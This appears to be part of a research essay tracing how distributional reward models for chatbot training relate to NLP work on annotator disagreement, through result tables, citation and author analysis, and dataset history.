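The researchers compared the scores with the separate ratings that several people had given each response in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. One baseline used the overall mix of human ratings for every response. Another used a single Gaussian for every response, and a third predicted one score per response with no spread. Lower distances are better:

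| | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Overall mix of ratings | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| One Gaussian for all | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single score | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

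(Two of the single-score model's helpfulness figures are identical to the Gaussian's, which looks like a copying error.)

For helpfulness, the diffusion model's predictions were closest to people's ratings on all three measures. For correctness, it did best only on the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes small errors less than large ones. On the other two measures, it did slightly worse than predicting the same mix of ratings for every response.

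The Manhattan distance of 0.907, out of a maximum of 2, partly reflects the small panels, which make low distances impossible. Suppose 5%, 15%, 60%, 15% and 5% of all possible annotators would give a response the five ratings, respectively. A model that predicted exactly those shares would still be about 0.68 away, on average, from the ratings of a random panel of four. By that standard, the diffusion model closed perhaps a third of the gap between the overall mix of ratings and a perfect prediction for helpfulness, and none of it for correctness.

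The researchers also checked whether the model predicts separate peaks when raters disagree. It predicted them for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. These predictions became more common as disagreement grew, but many were false alarms. About 43% of all responses had ratings two or more points apart, and this works out to about 53% among responses for which the model predicted separate peaks.

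The default settings may be part of the reason. The researchers chose them for accuracy in ranking responses, which doesn't guarantee a faithful distribution. A guidance setting of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned. They used 7, which exaggerates the influence of the text, because it raised the score on a ranking benchmark from 57.6 to 65.6. More denoising steps normally make sampling more exact, but increasing them from 10 to 100 lowered the score to 49.4.

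Training a chatbot with this reward model gave better results than training with two single-score models, as judged by GPT-4.1. That training used the average of the 32 sets of scores, so the improvement isn't evidence that the spread helps. Using the spread to pick the best of several responses helped very little. With 32 responses to choose from, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%.

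These are the closest comparisons with people that each method has had:

| Method | Source of the variation it learned | Closest comparison with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | A language model's guesses | People chose between finished chatbots |
| Dorka | Scores for attributes | Which response a benchmark prefers |
| Anchored Gaussian | Annotators' votes and another model's scores | Individual preferences |
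| Halpern and colleagues | Annotators' votes, without identities | Vote shares on new prompts |
| Diffusion model | Scores for attributes | Several people's ratings of each response |

Only the last two have been tested directly against how a group of real annotators divided. The diffusion model partly matched people's helpfulness ratings, and Halpern and colleagues' committee convincingly passed its test on Reddit summaries. Neither has beaten the simplest model designed for the same task. For ratings, that would be a classifier like Zhang and colleagues', and for votes, Bradley–Terry trained on every vote.

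## What citations, authors, data and methods show about descent

The mathematics in distributional reward models comes from game-playing agents, statistics, voting theory and image generation. The models may still descend from NLP's work on annotator disagreement, because researchers can take a method from one field and their reason for using it from another. Reference lists, author lists, acknowledgements and datasets give clues about where those reasons came from.

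A citation proves that the authors knew a work existed by the time they finished their own, but not that it influenced them. Authors also add references out of courtesy, to distinguish their own contribution, or because a reviewer asked, and they may not have read the work closely. Dorka cites the reward model by Li and colleagues and describes it as learning only from preferences, by making the preferred response more likely to rank higher. Li and colleagues actually trained it to predict what share of people would put a response in each of six categories.

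A missing citation proves even less, because authors can run short of space, know an idea under another name, or pick it up in conversation. A more informative test is whether the later paper would lose its dataset, its baseline or a central definition if the earlier work had never existed. If it would, it depends on the earlier work in a way that a passing mention can't show.

### Seven reference lists

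In this table, "none" means that the whole reference list contains nothing of the kind.

| Work | Disagreement research cited | Multi-principal or social choice work cited | Human judgments used | Authors' fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Two papers, both from 2023 | Games with several principals; voting rules | One choice per pair, half of them replaced by GPT-3.5's | AI safety, preference learning |
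| Li and colleagues | None | None | One choice per pair, given to a language model as a hint | Machine learning |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Jury Learning, DICES and two others | Social choice, but no games with several principals | Opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire | NLP, human–computer interaction, statistics |
| Dorka | None | None | Scores for attributes, from people and models | Reinforcement learning, robotics |
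| Zhang and colleagues | More than ten papers, from 2005 on | Social choice | Several people's labels for each pair | NLP |
| Halpern and colleagues | Evidence that annotators with the same recorded traits disagree | Social choice | Several people's labels for each pair, and model-based scores | Computational social choice |
| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* | Jury Learning and a paper on repeated labelling | Social choice | Several people's labels for each pair, and model-based scores | Statistics, data science |

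The NLP researchers cite the most disagreement research, and the two works from machine learning and reinforcement learning cite none. People cite the field they know, so we would expect some of this pattern even if the ideas had spread evenly, and the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

### The 2023 paper

The hidden context paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues lists 52 references, and only two concern annotator disagreement. Both appear in a single clause about "some work on explicitly modeling annotator disagreement". One, by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, presents a system that predicts the views of the group a comment targets. The other, by Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé, is about choosing which examples several people should label. They came out in May and July 2023, months before the hidden context paper appeared in December.

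The reference list includes no earlier work on disagreement. It omits Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had found two-peaked distributions of human judgments four years earlier. It also omits Jury Learning, the most similar NLP method, although it includes a paper on social media by three of Jury Learning's authors.

Their wording also suggests some distance from the field. They cite the high "intra-annotator disagreement" in Bai and colleagues' RLHF project to show that annotators may want different things. In NLP, that term means one person contradicting their own earlier answers, not differences between people. Someone who had spent years on annotator disagreement would be unlikely to confuse the two.

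The 2023 paper has closer links to safety research than to disagreement research. It cites the 2020 paper on assistance games with several principals as an example of mechanism design (the study of rules that give people a reason to be honest). That citation is as brief as the one to disagreement research, but Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both the 2020 and 2023 papers. Cassidy Laidlaw, another author of the 2023 paper, wrote a 2021 paper on preference learning with Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

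The acknowledgements support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Laidlaw had an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and Hadfield-Menell had a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences. A fellowship supports a person who may work on many things, so it shows which community the researchers belonged to, but not where they got a particular idea.

The paper depends on social choice theory and safety research but not, as far as its contents show, on NLP's disagreement research. Its main result needs voting theory for its interpretation, and its main experiment needs Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a set of jailbreaks that other safety researchers had collected. Removing the clause on annotator disagreement would not affect the theorem, the loss function or the experiment.

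This conclusion is less certain because Fleisig, Abebe and Klein worked at the University of California, Berkeley, as did Siththaranjan and Laidlaw. Ideas could have passed between them without being cited, and the 2023 paper names differences between annotators as one of its four kinds of hidden context. But the 2020 paper was a closer source for that idea, since it was already about a machine serving people with conflicting interests.

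### Soft labels without the literature

Li and colleagues posted their paper about two months after the hidden context paper and don't cite it. None of their 34 references concerns annotator disagreement or systems with several principals. Yet their training target, the share of simulated people who chose each category, is a soft label.

Their stated reasons are partly commercial. They note that chatbot providers collect feedback from many users, who may disagree about similar questions, and argue that using this feedback well would make the service more valuable. A company whose users cast conflicting votes could arrive at the idea of soft labels without reading any NLP research.

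The paper also differs from NLP practice in ways that suggest Li and colleagues weren't following it. They worried that unanimous labels would make the reward model overconfident, so when every simulated person chose the same category, they moved a small share, such as 0.1%, to the next most likely one. They took this technique, called label smoothing, from computer vision, and say it reflects natural variation in people's preferences. Disagreement researchers would normally measure that variation by asking more people.

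Li and colleagues simulated people such as a stern 60-year-old scientist and an impulsive 18-year-old, but didn't check whether real scientists or teenagers would give the answers the language model gave for them. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein had also used written descriptions of annotators, but they described real people and checked the predictions against those people's ratings. Knowing this earlier work might have prompted Li and colleagues to do a similar check.

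Dorka started instead from distributional regression. Six of the 42 references concern that method or its use in reinforcement learning, including Dorka's own 2022 paper in a robotics journal. Dorka's quantile reward model extends this work to language models. Dorka credits the 2023 paper with the idea that annotators' values might cause the spread.

Dorka's suggestions for future work include training on the raw, conflicting labels that several people give the same response, rather than on majority votes. Basile and colleagues had argued for keeping such labels three years earlier, and de Marneffe and colleagues had trained on them in 2012. Dorka cites neither, and came to the same proposal through distributional reinforcement learning.

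### Where the two lines meet

Zhang and colleagues draw on both lines of research. Their related work section has a paragraph headed "Annotator Disagreement in NLP", which cites eleven papers, from Poesio and Artstein's 2005 study of ambiguous pronouns to a 2024 survey of perspectivism. The eleven include papers by de Marneffe and colleagues and by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and one on the first Learning with Disagreements competition. A separate paragraph covers pluralistic reward models, including the 2023 method, which they also use as a baseline.

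Zhang and colleagues used the same methods as the NLP papers they cite. They read contested items and sorted the causes of disagreement, as Jiang and de Marneffe had done for natural language inference in 2022. To measure their own agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha and MASI, a distance that Rebecca Passonneau introduced to annotation research in 2006 for items that can have several labels at once. Co-author Valentina Pyatkin had already studied how the design of an annotation task affects disagreement.

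They built the reward model by changing the loss of the 2023 mean-and-variance model from the hidden context paper. The question, the data analysis and the soft-label training came from NLP research. This is the clearest case of descent from NLP, but the work also descends from the hidden context paper, and the NLP part came second.

Sorensen and colleagues had brought the two lines of research together slightly earlier. They argue that RLHF treats variation between people as noise when it should treat it as signal, and in support they cite the DICES dataset of chatbot safety ratings and the hidden context paper side by side. The disagreement research they cite is mostly about who annotators are, and they cite none of the long line of work on inference labels.

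Mitchell Gordon co-wrote both Jury Learning and the Roadmap, and the Roadmap's text also links the two. The Roadmap defines a juror as a function that takes a prompt and a response and gives a score, which is also the definition of a reward model. It then suggests training a separate reward model for each juror, and cites Jury Learning for the idea. Jury Learning's design was for classifying toxic comments, and the Roadmap proposes using it to train chatbots. But Gordon and colleagues had published Jury Learning at a conference on human–computer interaction, so it can't be credited entirely to NLP.

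The Roadmap doesn't cite the 2020 safety papers on serving several people, though it cites other work by both Critch and Krueger, who wrote one of those papers. That other work includes a 2018 research agenda on reward modelling that Krueger co-wrote. The Roadmap's funders included two US military research agencies and the Allen Institute for AI, but no foundation known mainly for AI safety. Sorensen and colleagues therefore took the vocabulary of alignment from safety research but apparently arrived at pluralism by other routes, including political philosophy.

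### Who collected the labels, and why

Data gives firmer evidence of descent than citations, because a model can only be trained on labels that already exist. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 made it possible to train reward models on several people's judgments of the same responses. Halpern and colleagues trained on both datasets, as did *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. *Diffusion Reward Models* compared its predictions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings.

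Three of the nine people who wrote Diverging Preferences had also created HelpSteer2, and its acknowledgments list three people who provided MultiPref. These connections explain how the researchers could release each annotator's labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues had called for such releases in 2021, but the shared goal doesn't show that their request prompted this one.

HelpSteer2 collected labels from several annotators per response, probably to get more reliable scores, since it removed the samples on which they disagreed most. This follows the older approach to annotation, which treats disagreement as a sign of poor data. That approach also produced the individual judgments that researchers later used to study disagreement.

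Another useful dataset came from OpenAI's RLHF project on Reddit summaries, which had bought extra labels for some comparisons to measure how well annotators agreed. Halpern and colleagues' committee of reward functions passed its most convincing test on these labels.

By contrast, none of the six works in the table that trained reward models used DICES, ChaosNLI or the toxicity ratings. DICES would have been a natural choice for a reward model of safety, since it has many people's judgments of chatbot replies. NLP therefore influenced the data through general annotation practice and the release of separate labels, not through the datasets that disagreement researchers had built.

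### How soft labels changed hands

By 2026, researchers could use soft labels without tracing them to NLP. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) credits the idea of treating disagreement as "informative soft labels" to Halpern and colleagues, who used that phrase in 2025. NLP researchers had been treating disagreement this way since at least 2012. A reader who knew only the 2026 paper might think the practice came from social choice theory.

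The same paper cites Jury Learning in its introduction to support the view that AI systems should account for varied preferences. It also cites Baumler and colleagues, the less prominent of the two disagreement papers in the 2023 reference list. The statisticians may have found it in that list or come across it independently. Neither citation affects the method, which depends on Thurstone's model and the problem of determining a spread from comparisons.

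Halpern and colleagues took their suggestions for using a committee of chatbots from the Roadmap: showing several answers together, letting a user choose a chatbot, or picking one at random according to its weight. Jury Learning influenced the Roadmap, which indirectly links disagreement research to the committee. But the central idea, a weighted set of complete rankings that reproduces the votes on every pair, belongs to social choice theory. Their proof that such a set is hard to find relies on the linear ordering polytope, a known geometric object from that field.

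The 2023 paper also cites *Generative Social Choice*, from the same year, whose authors included Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira. Both later worked on the committee of reward functions. Social choice researchers were therefore already writing about language models when the Borda result appeared, and didn't need to learn of the topic from NLP's disagreement research.

### Two retrospective accounts

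Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) present preference data as the next stage of human label variation. Plank coined that term, so this account comes from inside the field. It describes the problem well, because choosing between two chatbot responses is much the same job as labelling a comment, and a majority vote hides the same things in both.

Describing preference data as the next stage of disagreement research fits the history of Zhang and colleagues, who moved from NLP's questions about disagreement to preference data. It doesn't fit the history of the researchers who built the first distributional reward models, since they hadn't worked through the earlier stages. The description can also be a proposal for what disagreement researchers should study, and that proposal can be right even if reward models began outside their field.

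In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call disagreement research and distributional reward modeling complementary. That fits the evidence from Li and colleagues and Dorka better than descent does. They had ways to train a chatbot on a predicted distribution, but little evidence that the distribution matched real people's judgments. NLP researchers had spent years making that comparison, though they had rarely trained chatbots.

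Two fields can be complementary and still have influenced each other. Describing these two as complementary leaves out Gordon's later work on the Roadmap and the influence of both fields on Zhang and colleagues. The description is more accurate for 2023 than for later years.

### Could shared statistics explain the resemblance?

Researchers in both fields had conflicting votes and knew the same statistics, so they could have arrived at the same methods independently rather than by borrowing. To test this, we can separate features that any competent statistician might have chosen from those the two fields would be unlikely to share by coincidence.

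| Feature of a reward model | Source its designers credit | Earlier counterpart in disagreement research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian scores | Thurstone's model | Gaussian curves fitted to ratings, 2019 |
| Quantiles | Quantile regression and reinforcement learning | No close counterpart |
| Optimal-transport loss | Mathematics of optimal transport | A competition scored predictions this way in 2025, after the reward model |
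| Squared error between vote shares | Calibration | Comparison of predictions with vote shares, 2022 |
| A reward model for each juror | Jury Learning | The same |

The fourth row shows how similar the mathematics can be. Baan and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a model's probabilities and annotators' shares. If there are only two options, with predicted share $\hat{p}$ and actual share $p$, that distance is

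$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\hat{p} - p| + |(1 - \hat{p}) - (1 - p)|\big) = |\hat{p} - p|$$

Halpern and colleagues average the square of the same quantity, the difference between predicted and actual shares. But anyone who wants the two to match is likely to start with that difference, so this similarity is poor evidence of borrowing.

Suppose researchers who had learned from disagreement research would use soft labels 90% of the time, and those who had never heard of it would use them 60% of the time. If descent and independent invention were equally likely at the start, finding soft labels would raise the probability of descent only from 50% to 60%. A separate reward model for each member of a "jury" is much more distinctive. If the corresponding rates were 20% and 0.2%, finding this feature would raise the probability of descent from 50% to 99%.

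Independent invention is therefore a good explanation for most of the output formats and losses, but a poor one for the Roadmap's jurors and for the way Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements and measured their own agreement. In those cases, the evidence for borrowing includes citations and the authors' earlier work as well as resemblance.

Statistics also can't explain why researchers used a spread of scores to represent differences among people. The same Gaussian can represent a reward model's uncertainty from lack of data, and many RLHF researchers used it that way. Siththaranjan and colleagues explicitly rejected that reading and attributed the spread to hidden context. Dorka later described their paper as being about "the diverse values of annotators", a narrower idea that the paper's main experiment hadn't tested. Zhang and colleagues then tested that idea on real annotators,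 using methods from NLP.
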